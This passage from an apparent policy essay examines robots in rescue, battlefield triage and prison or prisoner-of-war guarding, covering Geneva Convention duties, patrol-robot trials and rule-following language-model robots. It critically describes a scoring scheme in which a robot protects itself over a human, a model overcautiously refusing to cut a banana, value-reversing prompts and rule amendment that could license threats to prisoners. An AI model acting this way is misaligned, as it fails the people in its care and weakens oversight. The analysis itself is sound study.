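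The scoring also does not always put human safety first. Suppose one option gives the human a safety of 0.7, while another raises it to 0.9 but lowers the robot's own safety to 0.1. If nobody has given an order, the first option scores 0.7, reflecting the human's safety, and the second scores no more than 0.1, reflecting the robot's. The robot would protect itself and leave the human less safe. Comparing human safety first, and using the other factors only to break ties, would avoid this.

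A robot that blocks someone for his own good can also confine him. A guard robot can stop a prisoner from walking into a minefield, but the same movement could keep him from reaching a latrine. A small change in the robot's scoring could even make it steer people towards danger, which is a problem for testing and oversight.

### Two people in danger

Winfield, Blum and Liu tried an earlier version of the method in 2014, with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole in the floor. When one robot standing in for a human headed for the hole, the rescuer robot could intercept it. The researchers then sent two towards the hole at once, and in 14 of 33 trials the rescuer hesitated so long that it saved neither.

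The robot kept re-evaluating its options as everyone moved, so a small change in position could make the other rescue look better. It broke no prohibition while it hesitated, but it failed because it had no rule for choosing one of the two people and sticking to that choice.

The 0.2 lead required by the 2017 software reduces this switching but would not settle a tie. If two rescues had equal scores, the software, as described, would impose neither, and the robot would carry on with whatever it was doing before. A better rule would be to choose at random when the scores are close, start at once, and change course only if the chosen rescue becomes hopeless or the other becomes much more urgent.

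### Two wounded soldiers and one health pack

The RAIR Lab at Rensselaer built a similar dilemma in a simulated world. A robot must give a health pack to every injured soldier, but there are two injured soldiers and only one pack. The robot's obligations are encoded in DCEC, from which it infers that it cannot fulfil both in the ordinary way. It then looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack, and uses it if it satisfies the obligations well enough. If it finds none, it chooses between the soldiers anyway.

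This avoids the paralysis of Winfield's robot, but it leaves open whom the robot should choose. Now suppose that one of the soldiers is an enemy prisoner. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only medical priorities, so the robot may not prefer its own side's soldier because of his uniform. With invented figures, the options might be:

| Use of the pack | Friendly soldier survives | Prisoner survives | Expected survivors |
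|---|---|---|---|
| All to the friendly soldier | 95% | 30% | 1.25 |
| Half to each | 90% | 45% | 1.35 |
| All to the prisoner | 80% | 80% | 1.60 |

The prisoner should get the pack, because he is in greater danger and it would help him more. Dividing it would lower the expected number of survivors, even though it looks fair and gives both men something. An engineer who writes the obligation as "give each wounded man some treatment" could make the robot choose the worse result.

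The medical answer is less clear if the prisoner is almost certain to die. Suppose the pack would raise his chance of survival only from 2% to 6%. He would still get it under a rule of treating the most urgent case first, but the friendly soldier, who gains 15 percentage points, would get it under a rule of doing the most good. Both rules rest on medical reasons, and Article 12 does not make clear which one to use. It does prohibit using the first rule when the dying man is a friend and the second when he is an enemy.

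Adding military value to the score would also violate the article. The friendly soldier may be able to fight again next week, but that is not a medical reason. The robot should not break ties in favour of its own side either, because prisoners would then lose every one of hundreds of ties, even if each decision looked harmless by itself. Choosing at random would be fairer and would take no time.

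### Copying a trusted medic

Even experienced medics disagree about triage, the sorting of casualties by priority. In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called In the Moment to study such decisions. It investigates whether software can match the way a trusted person decides, rather than assuming a single right answer, and whether a match makes people more willing to hand decisions over to the software.

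In one paper from the programme, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu and colleagues tested language models on 62 triage scenarios. They labelled the choices with six attributes of a decision-maker, including fairness and moral desert (what a patient deserves). Written instructions could shift the models' choices towards a given attribute. The models, such as Llama 2, are now well out of date, so the exact scores matter less than the method.

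The method does not by itself ensure equal care for an enemy. Suppose the chosen medic treats a comrade before an equally injured prisoner in nine cases out of ten. Software that copied him perfectly would do the same and still receive a perfect alignment score. An attribute such as moral desert makes the problem worse if the software treats an enemy fighter as less deserving. Given the attitudes in the 2006 US Army survey, a commander could easily choose the wrong person as the model.

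A designer could use the law to limit what the software copies from medics. The software could still learn how much risk to take with an uncertain diagnosis, or when to stop treating a hopeless case, but it should not learn from them how much an enemy's life is worth. Deleting the patient's nationality from the data would help, but the software might still infer it from his language, boots or the tent he is in.

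A simple test would be to run every scenario twice, with the same injuries but the two patients' uniforms swapped. The pack should go to the same wound both times. If it goes to the same uniform instead, the software fails, however closely its choices match the medic's. This test would not show whether the triage was medically good, since software that always neglected the worst injuries could also pass.

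### Evacuation by robot in Ukraine

Remote-controlled robots already carry people out of danger in Ukraine. Wilkins (2026), in *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot*, relays a BBC report about Antonina Horuzha, a 77-year-old woman who was struggling to leave the ruined town of Lyman and had expected to lie down among the trees and die. Operators from Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps sent a ground robot to her. They had attached a scrap of blanket with the message "grandma, sit down" so that she would not mistake the machine for an enemy.

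The operators handled every part of the duty to help. They learned that Horuzha needed rescuing, found a vehicle, judged when to go and decided to go to her. The case is good evidence that a robot can carry a civilian out, but it provides no evidence that software can decide to do so. The rescue also depended on Horuzha being able to read the message and climb on. An unconscious soldier would need someone to lift him onto the robot, or a machine built to lift him without making his injuries worse.

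Wilkins also reports that ground robots routinely evacuate wounded troops and carry food and ammunition to the front. A robot that does both jobs is a lawful target when it takes ammunition forward, but the wounded soldiers it brings back are protected. The two trips may look the same to an enemy drone operator. Separate, clearly marked evacuation robots would reduce this danger, though an army with too few robots will be tempted to use each one for everything.

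The robots may also enlarge the duty to collect the wounded, because that duty requires each side to take all possible measures. A commander could once excuse leaving the wounded in a field under drone attack by saying that medics sent there would only have been killed. That excuse is weaker if he can send a robot, whether the wounded are his own or the enemy's. He may still need the robot elsewhere, but then he has to justify the choice on medical grounds.

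### Rescue at sea

Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention, which covers war at sea, similarly requires the parties to take all possible measures without delay after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. In peacetime, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to require a ship's master to help people in danger of being lost at sea, as far as possible without serious danger to the ship, its crew or its passengers.

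An uncrewed vessel has no crew or passengers to endanger, so much of that exception does not apply. It may also have no master on board, so someone ashore has to receive the distress call and have the authority to divert the vessel, or nobody will carry out the duty.

Small remote-controlled craft have already helped swimmers. In 2016 an American team took EMILY, a motorised rescue buoy that people can hold on to, to the Greek island of Lesbos to assist refugees arriving by sea. An explosive drone boat can sink a warship but cannot take anyone on board, so the state that sends it has to find another way to help the survivors. It could send a second vessel with life rafts, report the survivors' position, or ask neutral ships to pick them up, which Article 21 of the Second Convention allows.

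Enemy sailors taken on board would become prisoners of war. An uncrewed vessel would then be a place of custody, and whoever controls it would need to stock it with water, blankets and some means of communication before it left port.

The Monterey lifeboat mission covers the period before such a vessel arrives. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's published file, the robot finds the boat, marks it with a beacon, stays nearby and makes periodic reports. It then checks whether another vessel or aircraft has relieved it, and if not, it goes back to tracking. This mission encodes the duty to help better than the overboard mission does, because the robot normally stays until someone else takes over.

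The file also contains three goals for low fuel: make the best effort with the remaining power, consider landing on the lifeboat or attaching to it, and keep the beacon going. An officer who read the list would find this plan sensible, but no branch from any other goal leads to these three, so a robot that followed the branches would never use it. The ontology has a note that every goal must be able to follow the first one, but its formula expresses only half of this rule, so the reasoner finds no contradiction.

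## Robots as guards in prisons and prisoner-of-war camps

Captivity can last for years, and guards spend most of that time on routine work, such as patrolling, counting prisoners, passing on requests and noticing when someone has stopped eating. Prisons have so far tried robots mainly for patrols.

### What guard robots have done

In 2012 a prison in Pohang, South Korea, tested three patrol robots for a month. *Robot guards being tested in South Korea* (Yirka, 2012) describes robots that moved by themselves within set areas, carried several cameras and analysed prisoners' behaviour. When the software found signs of trouble, it alerted human guards, who decided what to do. Navigation tags on the corridor ceilings guided the robots, and a guard could take over with an iPad, according to Digital Trends' *Meet South Korea's new robotic prison guards*. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korean robot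 prison guards* (2011) puts the cost at $864,000 and describes night patrols with sensors meant to detect injured prisoners as well as hostile ones.

These robots were not involved in using force. In The Week's *South Korea's 'humane and friendly' robotic prison guards*, the project's leader, Lee Baik-chul of Kyonggi University, calls them "helpers" whose job is not to crack down on violent prisoners. The organisers do not appear to have published an evaluation, so it is unclear how many emergencies the robots detected or how often they called guards unnecessarily.

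Yirka doubted that the prison needed robots, because cameras connected to a computer could have done most of the work. He also thought the government was testing its robotics on prisoners because they could not object, a complaint that would apply even if the robots had worked perfectly.

South Korea's current plans rely more on data analysis. In *Inside Korea's plan for AI-aided prisons* (The Korea Times, 2026), Lee Hong-yeon explains that the Korea Correctional Service wants software to detect warning signs of violence, self-harm and escape, while people continue to decide on treatment and parole. The Ministry of Justice's press release *인공지능으로 교정사고 막고 맞춤 처우”… 한·영·일 전문가들 해법 모색* (2026) announced a workshop with Japanese and British officials as part of a project to build a platform for analysing prison data.

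Russia's prison service has tried patrol robots at two institutions in the Samara region. The robots can patrol alone or under an operator's control, and they automatically record breaches of prison rules (CNews, *В России тестируется робот-патрульный, который будет следить за заключенными*, 2026). The service told Lenta.ru that it wanted to reduce the load on staff and prevent offences (*В российских колониях начали работать роботы-патрульные*, 2026). Neither report mentions a weapon or any other means of force. The service claims to have assessed the robots' effectiveness, their reliability in different conditions and their compatibility with existing security systems, but appears not to have published any figures.

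Singapore's prison service has gone further by planning a three-month trial, starting in October 2026, of PROTECT, a 510-kilogram robot that carries pepper spray. Mesazhi's *Singapori do të përdorë robotë për të ndërhyrë gjatë përleshjeve në burgje* reports that three of these robots would patrol the yards of three institutions and send live video and sound to a control centre. During a fight, the robot would tell prisoners to move away and spray those who disobeyed, from up to five metres. The article does not specify who triggers the spray, but a person probably does, because the prison service said the robot could not yet detect or respond to incidents by itself.

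Disobedience is a poor test of who deserves to be sprayed, because an attacker may have pinned the prisoner to the ground, or the prisoner may be deaf and not have heard the warning. The operator would have to check for both possibilities before spraying anyone.

No evaluation of PROTECT seems to be public, and the trial could show little about the robots' effect on violence. Singapore recorded 76.7 assaults per 10,000 prisoners in 2025, up from 54.4 in 2024. If the three institutions held 1,000 prisoners each (an invented figure), there would be about six assaults in three months at the 2025 rate, including those indoors. A drop by half could easily be due to chance. The trial could still show whether prisoners understand the warnings and how often the spray reaches bystanders.

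Guard robots have also been used outside prisons. Proof News, a news organisation, counted at least 21 security-robot systems deployed in the United States over a decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). McAllister's *Stranger Than Science Fiction* (2017) describes the SGR-A1, a Samsung sentry on the border between the two Koreas, as able to select and shoot targets without an operator. But keeping people out of an area does not bring a captor's duties to provide for them.

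### The tasks of guarding

A prison's "robot guard" is a machine for some of a guard's tasks. Each task involves a different duty, and a test can check only part of each duty.

| Task | Duty at stake | What a test can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Protect prisoners from violence and self-harm without needless exposure | Time from a staged incident to an alert, and who can open the footage | Whether the surveillance is excessive |
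| Controlling movement | Confine people no more than the law allows | Whether prisoners can reach every area open to them | Whether a new restriction is necessary |
| Answering requests | Hear requests and complaints, and reply to them | Time until a named person replies | Whether the reply is fair |
| Noticing illness | Provide medical care | Time from a staged collapse to a medic's arrival | Whether a quiet prisoner is ill |
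| Searching | Respect dignity and privacy | Whether a reason for the search is on record | Whether the search is really harassment |
| Restraining | Use the least force for the shortest time | Pressure, duration and the order that authorised it | Whether the prisoner is still dangerous |
| Questioning | Obtain no answers by coercion | Length of session, language, and any loss of food or sleep after a refusal | Whether the setting amounts to a threat |

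Software that watches prisoners for rare emergencies can raise many false alarms, even though watching looks like the easiest task to automate. Suppose it checks 1,000 prisoners every night, and on one night in ten one of them is about to harm himself. The software detects 90% of such cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other prisoners each night. Over ten nights, it will probably catch the one real emergency, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms. This may be acceptable if a guard answers each alarm by knocking and asking how the prisoner is, but moving every flagged prisoner to a bare observation cell would be a serious harm.

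Illness is harder for a robot to notice because a sick prisoner may do nothing that a sensor detects. A man who has stopped talking to his cellmates can look calm on camera. A human guard who has known him for months might notice the change. A prison that gives the patrols to a robot could unintentionally lose the guards' familiarity with prisoners.

Under the Nelson Mandela Rules, prisoners must have an opportunity to make requests or complaints every day, and the prison must deal with them promptly. A robot guard can recognise speech and record a request and its time, but the prison has met its duty only when somebody with authority replies. A test of the robot should therefore measure the time until that reply, not the time until an automatic acknowledgement.

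Yirka reported that the organisers of the Pohang trial hoped robots would one day search prisoners, perhaps by frisking them. The Mandela Rules require trained staff of the same sex as the prisoner to carry out strip searches in private. If a person watched the images from a robot's search, the prison would still have to choose someone of the prisoner's sex and keep everyone else away from the screen, even if it argued that a robot can search anyone because it has no sex.

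The rules on force already limit what a robot may do when it starts to restrain a prisoner, so the remaining problem is when it should let go. A machine can hold someone for hours without getting tired, so it needs a time limit and an order from a named official. When the time runs out, it should release the prisoner or call someone to him, because an operator who has to remember to end the restraint will sometimes forget.

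### A prison system in a prisoner-of-war camp

The ICRC published Hackett and Comninos' analysis of artificial intelligence in detention in November 2025. Their central principle is that humans must make the legal determinations, which still allows software to make recommendations. For instance, a program could flag a prisoner as dangerous, but an officer would have to decide whether the law allowed any response.

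They also argue that keeping order in a camp depends on regular, meaningful contact between guards and detainees, which helps guards understand what is happening and builds some trust. They acknowledge that software for managing movement could let an army use fewer guards and send the rest to other work, including combat. A commander would find that attractive, but the saving comes partly from reducing the contact that keeps the camp orderly.

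Hackett and Comninos describe two ways in which software can fail when an army moves it to a new setting. A program trained on one population may misread another, for example by treating a gesture that is normal in the prisoners' culture as aggressive. Software that applies the rules of a high-security prison is also legally too harsh for prisoners of war, whose captivity is not a punishment.

Suppose prison software flags any group of more than five people in a yard. This might help prison staff prevent a gang attack, but in a prisoner-of-war camp it would flag men playing football. Retraining the software on images from the camp would correct recognition errors but not this problem, because the software would recognise the footballers accurately and still apply the wrong rule.

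The law also requires captors to treat prisoners of war on broadly the same terms as their own soldiers. A camp commander can therefore ask whether the army would accept the same monitoring in its own barracks. Some differences are legitimate, since soldiers in barracks are not trying to escape, but each one needs a reason.

The danger is greater for civilians whom a state interns for security reasons, because the software may influence the decision to intern them. They have a right to challenge their internment, but Hackett and Comninos point out that the authorities may not fully understand an opaque program's recommendation and may also keep information secret for military reasons. If a guard robot's incident reports affect the decision on whether to release an internee, he needs enough access to them to dispute a mistake.

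### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) is the most detailed international text on artificial intelligence in prisons and probation. It is guidance to governments and does not bind them like a treaty. South Korea, Russia and Singapore are not members of the Council. The text names neither robots nor the use of force, but its definition of AI includes systems whose outputs may influence physical environments, which fits a patrol robot. These provisions matter most for guarding:

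- General provisions b and d keep public authorities fully responsible and allow AI to assist staff but not to replace them. A robot bought mainly to reduce the number of guards would fail this condition, and Yirka reports that cutting staffing costs was a main aim in Pohang.
- Point 2 calls for liability for any unlawful harm.
- Point 4 allows AI only if it is strictly necessary and has the least negative impact on human rights. A prison would have to compare a robot with simpler options. Fixed cameras might be cheaper, but a robot that passes once an hour might intrude less.
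- Point 6 calls for human review and an effective way to complain when a decision based on AI affects someone's rights.
- Point 8 protects positive relations between staff and offenders, and points 21 to 23 prevent technology from replacing face-to-face contact, including medical care.
- Point 14 limits the use of biometric data to controlled settings, to avoid false positives and indiscriminate collection. Face recognition on a robot in a crowded yard would be hard to justify.
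- Point 15 requires security uses to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and forbids AI to cause intentional physical or mental harm or suffering under any circumstances.
- Point 16 asks governments to consult prison services about which tasks staff need help with.
- Point 17 places electronic monitoring under regular human control.
- Points 18 and 20 permit automatic alerts when someone breaks a rule, but leave final responsibility with professionals and forbid automated decisions based on a risk assessment. A robot may therefore report that a prisoner is in the wrong corridor, but may not decide to lock him in his cell.
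- Point 28 calls for regular evaluation by independent, competent evaluators.

Point 15 most directly affects the use of force. Pepper spray works by causing pain, so a robot that used it autonomously would almost certainly violate the provision. A remote-controlled sprayer is less clear, because a prison could argue that the operator caused the pain and the AI only steered the robot. That reading would leave a large loophole, since the prison could avoid the ban by adding a trigger for a person to press without thinking.

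Holding a violent prisoner is easier to reconcile with the text if the purpose is to stop an attack and any pain is unintended. But an engineer who made the robot's grip painful so that prisoners would obey sooner would violate it, even if the grip caused no injury.

### Whether a machine can treat anyone humanely

The argument from empathy is that humane treatment requires someone who can respond to suffering. Hackett and Comninos write that AI systems cannot feel pain, doubt or compassion, and that no algorithm can replace human empathy, discretion or judgement. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, argues that caring about someone combines beliefs, intentions and emotions, and that robots have none of these. In his view, a robot can comply with a rule against killing by not killing anyone, but its reason for complying cannot be that killing is wrong.

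A robot therefore cannot be a humane guard in the sense that a person can, but it does not follow that prisoners under its care are treated inhumanely. Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention regulates how captors treat prisoners, not how they feel about them. A guard who despises his prisoners complies with it if he feeds them, protects them and speaks to them decently, and a machine that delivers water helps its users comply too.

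Empathy still has a practical use that is hard to replace. McAllister quotes a warning that a prisoner whose captor is a machine has no one to plead with. Prisoners often plead for reasons that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. For example, a prisoner may beg not to return to his tent because the other men have discovered that he is an informer. If the software has no category for this, it may send him back while appearing to follow every rule. Prisoners therefore need a way to reach a person who can change the decision. Testers can check whether this is possible by staging requests that the software was not built to handle.

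The argument from dignity concerns being under a machine's control, even when nothing goes wrong. One part of this concern, the loss of human contact, can be measured. The Mandela Rules define solitary confinement as confinement for at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact, and they prohibit it for more than 15 consecutive days. If a prisoner is locked in his cell for 23 hours a day and has meaningful contact only with guards, replacing their visits with robots could put him in solitary confinement without anyone ordering it. The prison should record his hours of human contact and exclude conversations with robots.

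A defender of machine guards can reply that many prisoners would prefer less contact with some of their guards. A robot does not take bribes, enjoy humiliating people or beat someone out of frustration. The US Army survey of troops' attitudes that Arkin cites gives some support to this reply. Hackett and Comninos accept that AI might bring more consistency and impartiality, but they warn that biased data can reproduce and amplify unfair treatment.

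Consistency is valuable only if the rule is good. Suppose a camp commander orders twenty human guards to withhold blankets as a punishment. Some may refuse, and others may quietly hand out blankets anyway. Twenty robots with the same software would all obey. They would also all repeat a programmer's mistake, while human guards would probably make different ones.

Remote control further weakens the case for robot guards, because a cruel operator can use the robot to mistreat prisoners. The case for robots is therefore strongest where they record what guards do and send the footage to an inspector outside the camp commander's control. Robots can do this without replacing any guards, so prisoners keep their contact with decent guards and gain some protection from the others.

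### Whether a robot can hold authority

A guard also gives orders, so a robot guard raises the question of whether prisoners have any duty to obey it. Miller defines institutional authority as power over someone that is both morally and institutionally legitimate for some range of tasks. He mainly discusses robots as subordinates, and asks whether they can be under a person's authority or only under a person's causal control, like a tool. He argues that if robots cannot be under a person's authority, they cannot occupy institutional roles in any deep sense.

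His wider argument has three steps:

1. Institutional roles, such as that of a police officer, consist partly of rights and duties, many of which are also moral rights and duties.
2. Only a moral agent can recognise such rights and duties and act for their sake.
3. Existing robots are not moral agents, so they cannot hold these roles.

Miller accepts that robots may fill simple organisational roles, such as moving furniture in a warehouse, where success does not depend on moral judgement. Carrying meals in a prison might be such a role, but guarding is not, because a guard has powers over other people and has to judge when to use them.

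If Miller is right, a robot has no authority of its own to tell a prisoner to stop, but the prisoner may still have to obey. A red light has no authority of its own either, yet drivers must stop at it because it communicates a decision made by public authorities. A robot that announces the evening curfew likewise communicates the camp commander's decision.

The comparison works less well when software generates a new order, such as telling one prisoner to leave the yard because his risk score has risen. No official has made that decision. If the prisoner refuses and the prison wants to use force against him for resisting a lawful order, it will have to identify who gave the order. A sensible design would let the robot announce standing rules by itself but require a named officer to approve any order directed at an individual.

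Miller also doubts that engineers can find physical properties that correlate with moral ones reliably enough for a robot to detect moral properties by measuring physical ones. The table of guarding tasks depends on such substitutes. Some are useful, and the Third Geneva Convention requires monthly weighing to help check prisoners' health and nutrition. But a prisoner can keep his weight and still live in fear, so somebody has to look for what the measurements leave out. Miller limits his claims to existing and near-future robots, and does not try to prove that no machine could ever be a moral agent.

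### Interrogation by machine and the case for a treaty

Questioning is the task in which a prisoner most needs someone to notice when the session has gone too far. McAllister traces machine interrogation back to a 1983 CIA experiment in which a program called Analiza questioned one of the agency's own people, stored the topics covered and probed for weak points. The subject could end the session by switching the program off, an option a real detainee would not have.

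Later systems focused on detecting lies. Researchers at the University of Arizona built AVATAR, a border kiosk that asked travellers questions and monitored their eyes, voice and posture. One member of the team claimed up to 90% accuracy in the laboratory, compared with about 54% for human judges. If 5 of 100 detainees were lying and the machine was right about 90% of both liars and truthful people, it would correctly flag four or five liars and wrongly flag nine or ten truthful people. An interrogator who trusted it would put pressure on more innocent people than guilty ones.

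Sensors create a further problem with prisoners of war, who may refuse to give more than their identifying details. A machine could read out the names of ten villages and record which one made a silent prisoner's pulse rise. Whether this counts as coercion under Article 17 is debatable, since nobody has hurt or threatened him. The practice would still remove much of the protection his right to silence is meant to give.

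McAllister argues for an additional protocol to the United Nations Convention against Torture. Her main concern is intent, which is part of the Convention's definition of torture. With an autonomous interrogator, one person may design the software, another may switch it on, and the machine may inflict the suffering. Each person can then claim not to have intended that suffering. Product liability might end in a fine that an insurer pays, while a commander might escape responsibility by showing that he could not have predicted the machine's actions.

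Her protocol would define the violation by conduct rather than intent. It would state that using robots in interrogation can foreseeably lead to abuse, and would hold the people responsible for the robot liable. It would also cover the threat that a robot's presence alone may convey, and require states to meet again as the technology changed. She wants the drafters to understand the technology well enough to describe it accurately.

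Existing law already covers the clearest case, in which an officer uses a machine to hurt a prisoner for information. The officer intends the pain, and the machine is his tool. The protocol would matter more if software built for lawful questioning learned that frightening people produced answers and nobody was checking the transcripts. The prisoner would then suffer, although perhaps no one intended it.

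A standard based only on conduct might treat a careful officer whose machine malfunctioned once the same as one who had ignored ten complaints. McAllister's emphasis on foreseeable harm offers a way to distinguish the two officers, but the protocol would need to specify what an officer must check.

She considers the objection that a general convention on autonomous weapons would be better, and replies that states are more likely to update a treaty they have already accepted. To those who think the Convention is already adequate, she cites the "torture memos", in which US government lawyers interpreted its language so narrowly that it failed to restrain human interrogators. But a government willing to read the Convention that narrowly could do the same with a protocol. A state that wants to protect prisoners sooner could require a human interrogator to attend every session and stop it when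 necessary. It could also limit the length of sessions, since a machine could keep going long after the prisoner needed sleep.

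## Robots that take their rules in plain language

A programmer can put a limit on the length of an interrogation straight into software, because the limit is a number. To use "treat prisoners humanely" in a logic-based design, a person must first supply conditions and deadlines. A robot driven by a language model does not need this step, because an engineer can give the model the rule as an English sentence. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue or answer a piece of writing, and a vision-language model also accepts images. Such models have largely removed an old obstacle. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists in 2009 said they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were in English.

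Developers can put a rule such as "treat detainees humanely" in the prompt, which is the text the model receives with each request, or they can train the model on examples until its answers follow the rule. Either way, nobody defines "humanely". The model receives the rule, a picture of the scene and a proposed action, and produces an answer such as "violation: true".

In a demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a user pointed a camera at a hand on a chopping board and proposed using a nearby knife on whatever was on the board. The model gave a violation score of 92% and suggested removing the hand, citing a rule against harming living things that applied without mentioning chopping boards. The same system refused to let a user cut a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. An engineer can trace a bad result in a logical system to a particular formula, but could not fix this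 mistake by correcting a faulty line.

### AutoRT's rules for office robots

An early large trial of written rules was AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system that sent robots around offices and kitchens to collect training data. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, report that 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks over seven months. For each attempt, the system went through these steps:

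1. A vision-language model described the scene in words and named five objects in it.
2. A language model, with the rules in its prompt, proposed tasks.
3. A language model checked each task against the rules and either rejected it or assigned it to a human operator or an autonomous program.
4. The system picked one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempted it.

Ahn and colleagues called the rules a robot constitution. It began with a version of Asimov's laws that put the robot's self-protection above obedience. They removed the clause against letting a human come to harm "through inaction" because the robot could do so little. The constitution then listed things the robot should not touch and its physical limits, such as having only one arm. A further rule banned any task involving humans, animals or other living things.

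These choices were sensible for a robot that tidies desks. In a prison camp, the same constitution would forbid the robot to hit or bandage a prisoner, and would not require it to bring him water.

The researchers tested the rules in five scenes containing people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. With no rules and no filter, 9 of 50 proposed tasks (18%) were safe. With the constitution in the proposal prompt, 35 of 50 (70%) were safe. When the constitution was also added to the filter, 25 of the 30 tasks it accepted (83%) were safe. In a separate sample of ordinary proposals, the filter caught only 17 of the 31 tasks it should have rejected, and human operators stopped the other 14.

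Ahn and colleagues state that a prompt does not guarantee obedience. Their robots also stopped when the force on a joint became too high, had an emergency button, and worked within sight of a supervisor unless their area was barricaded.

### Rules generated from pictures

People wrote AutoRT's rules by hand. Sermanet and colleagues wanted to cover rare dangers that no author would list, so they had models generate the rules:

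1. Take an ordinary photograph of a home or office.
2. Ask a vision-language model for a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child, and have an image generator make the change.
3. Ask for good and bad instructions a robot might receive there, and for a rule that would prevent the bad ones.
4. Merge thousands of such rules into a shorter list, leaving out a new rule if it overlaps with an existing one or creates an ethical problem.
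5. Amend each rule by asking a language model for a situation in which the rule gives a bad result, then for a new wording that handles it, and repeat.

The amending step would be risky for rules about prisoners. In the researchers' example, Asimov's ban on injuring humans would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, and an amendment about minimising harm solves this. The same procedure could undermine the rule "do not threaten a prisoner who refuses to answer". A language model could easily generate a case in which the prisoner knows where a bomb is, and the amendment would then permit the threat. Article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention contains no such exception. Anyone using this method for robots that deal with prisoners would have to exempt the law's absolute prohibitions from amendment.

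The same process produced questions for a test called the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on emergency-department injury reports and on dilemmas, some from science fiction. Its validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 items as desirable or undesirable. A model's alignment score is the share of its answers that match people's. The researchers also ran the test with a prompt that reversed the model's ideas of good and bad, to find out how much depended on the written rules alone. These are some of the scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of the time:

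| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the last row. In normal use, the constitution with the best average improved the score by only about four percentage points, and one answer in eight was still wrong. That gain is uncertain because, without a constitution, the model had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. Constitutions are more useful as protection against a badly behaved model, since a specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" leaves less to the model's own values.

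The 128 amended rules that provide that protection run to about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before use, but a camp commander could hardly review one this long. The set of 32 rules in the third row is 24 times shorter and scores almost as well.

The source of the rules affects their content. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) generated rules from a model's recollection of 824 works, mostly of science fiction. Constitutions made from these rules raised agreement with people from 79.4% to 95.8% on questions drawn from those works. One raw rule, derived from the play *R.U.R.*, lets a robot start violence against humans "in immediate self-defense". This would be a bad rule for a robot guard, which has no life to defend. The researchers acknowledge that fiction biases some rules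 towards conflict.

Rules written for homes cause a different problem, because they can forbid necessary actions. One of the image-based constitutions requires the robot to obtain consent before any action, but a guard cannot obtain consent before locking a gate. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) prints a constitution of 63 rules that a robot planner received with every query. One rule requires the robot to avoid actions that could cause people harm or discomfort. Read literally, that rule would stop the robot from pressing on a bleeding wound.

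The labels are also a problem, because they record what people prefer rather than what the law requires. If a custody benchmark took its correct answers from a vote among troops like those in the 2006 US Army survey, it could reward a robot for breaking the Geneva Conventions.

### Stated limits and moving pictures

A second version of the benchmark tested whether newer models obey physical limits stated in their instructions. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, gave models rules such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked them to point at suitable objects in a picture. The models pointed at a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of the 164 cases. Further training on only 200 examples produced a model with fewer violations than any of the others, so it may take fairly little training to reduce this weakness.

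The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the time identified the likely injury in written scenarios with an average accuracy of 92.3%. A guard robot works from video, and two of the models were much less accurate with video than with text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Smaller models, which a robot can run on board without a radio link, generally scored lower still. Newer models may do better, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that control robots, found that safety benchmarks had not kept up with what the models can do.

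### Tests on the law of war

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested eight language models on international humanitarian law. They wrote 322 requests that would violate the 161 rules in the ICRC's collection of customary law. The rules require humane treatment of prisoners and ban torturing them, so this test comes closest to the treatment of detainees. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), and the best, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, refused more than 98%. The best models therefore complied with at most six requests, while a model that refused 90% complied with about 32.

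Mavi and colleagues also gave the models a short safety prompt based on humanitarian and human rights law. The prompt made most models explain their refusals better. The models were still weaker when a request used technical language or asked for computer code, which matters because orders to a robot often take that form.

High refusal rates are good evidence that these models can recognise an openly unlawful request in text, but poor evidence of how they would handle custody. A model that refused everything would score 100% but fail in a guard robot's duties to provide for detainees. Developers may also remove the refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that closed military models should not refuse at all.

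Fair treatment is a separate concern. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested language models for direct discrimination in robot tasks, including rescue and help at home, and called for routine risk assessments. It cites an earlier finding that a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. A robot with that fault could follow the rule "never harm a human" exactly and still protect some prisoners less than others.

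Nobody appears to have published a test in which a robot driven by a language model looks after a prisoner. The robot benchmarks draw their scenarios from homes, offices, accidents and fiction, and the test on international humanitarian law involves no robot.

### A prisoner who refuses food

A custody rule for a language model could be this sentence: "Make sure every prisoner in your custody has enough to eat, and treat him humanely." The first half can also be a DCEC formula like the earlier one for water, with ℓ as the last moment at which a meal would still be on time:

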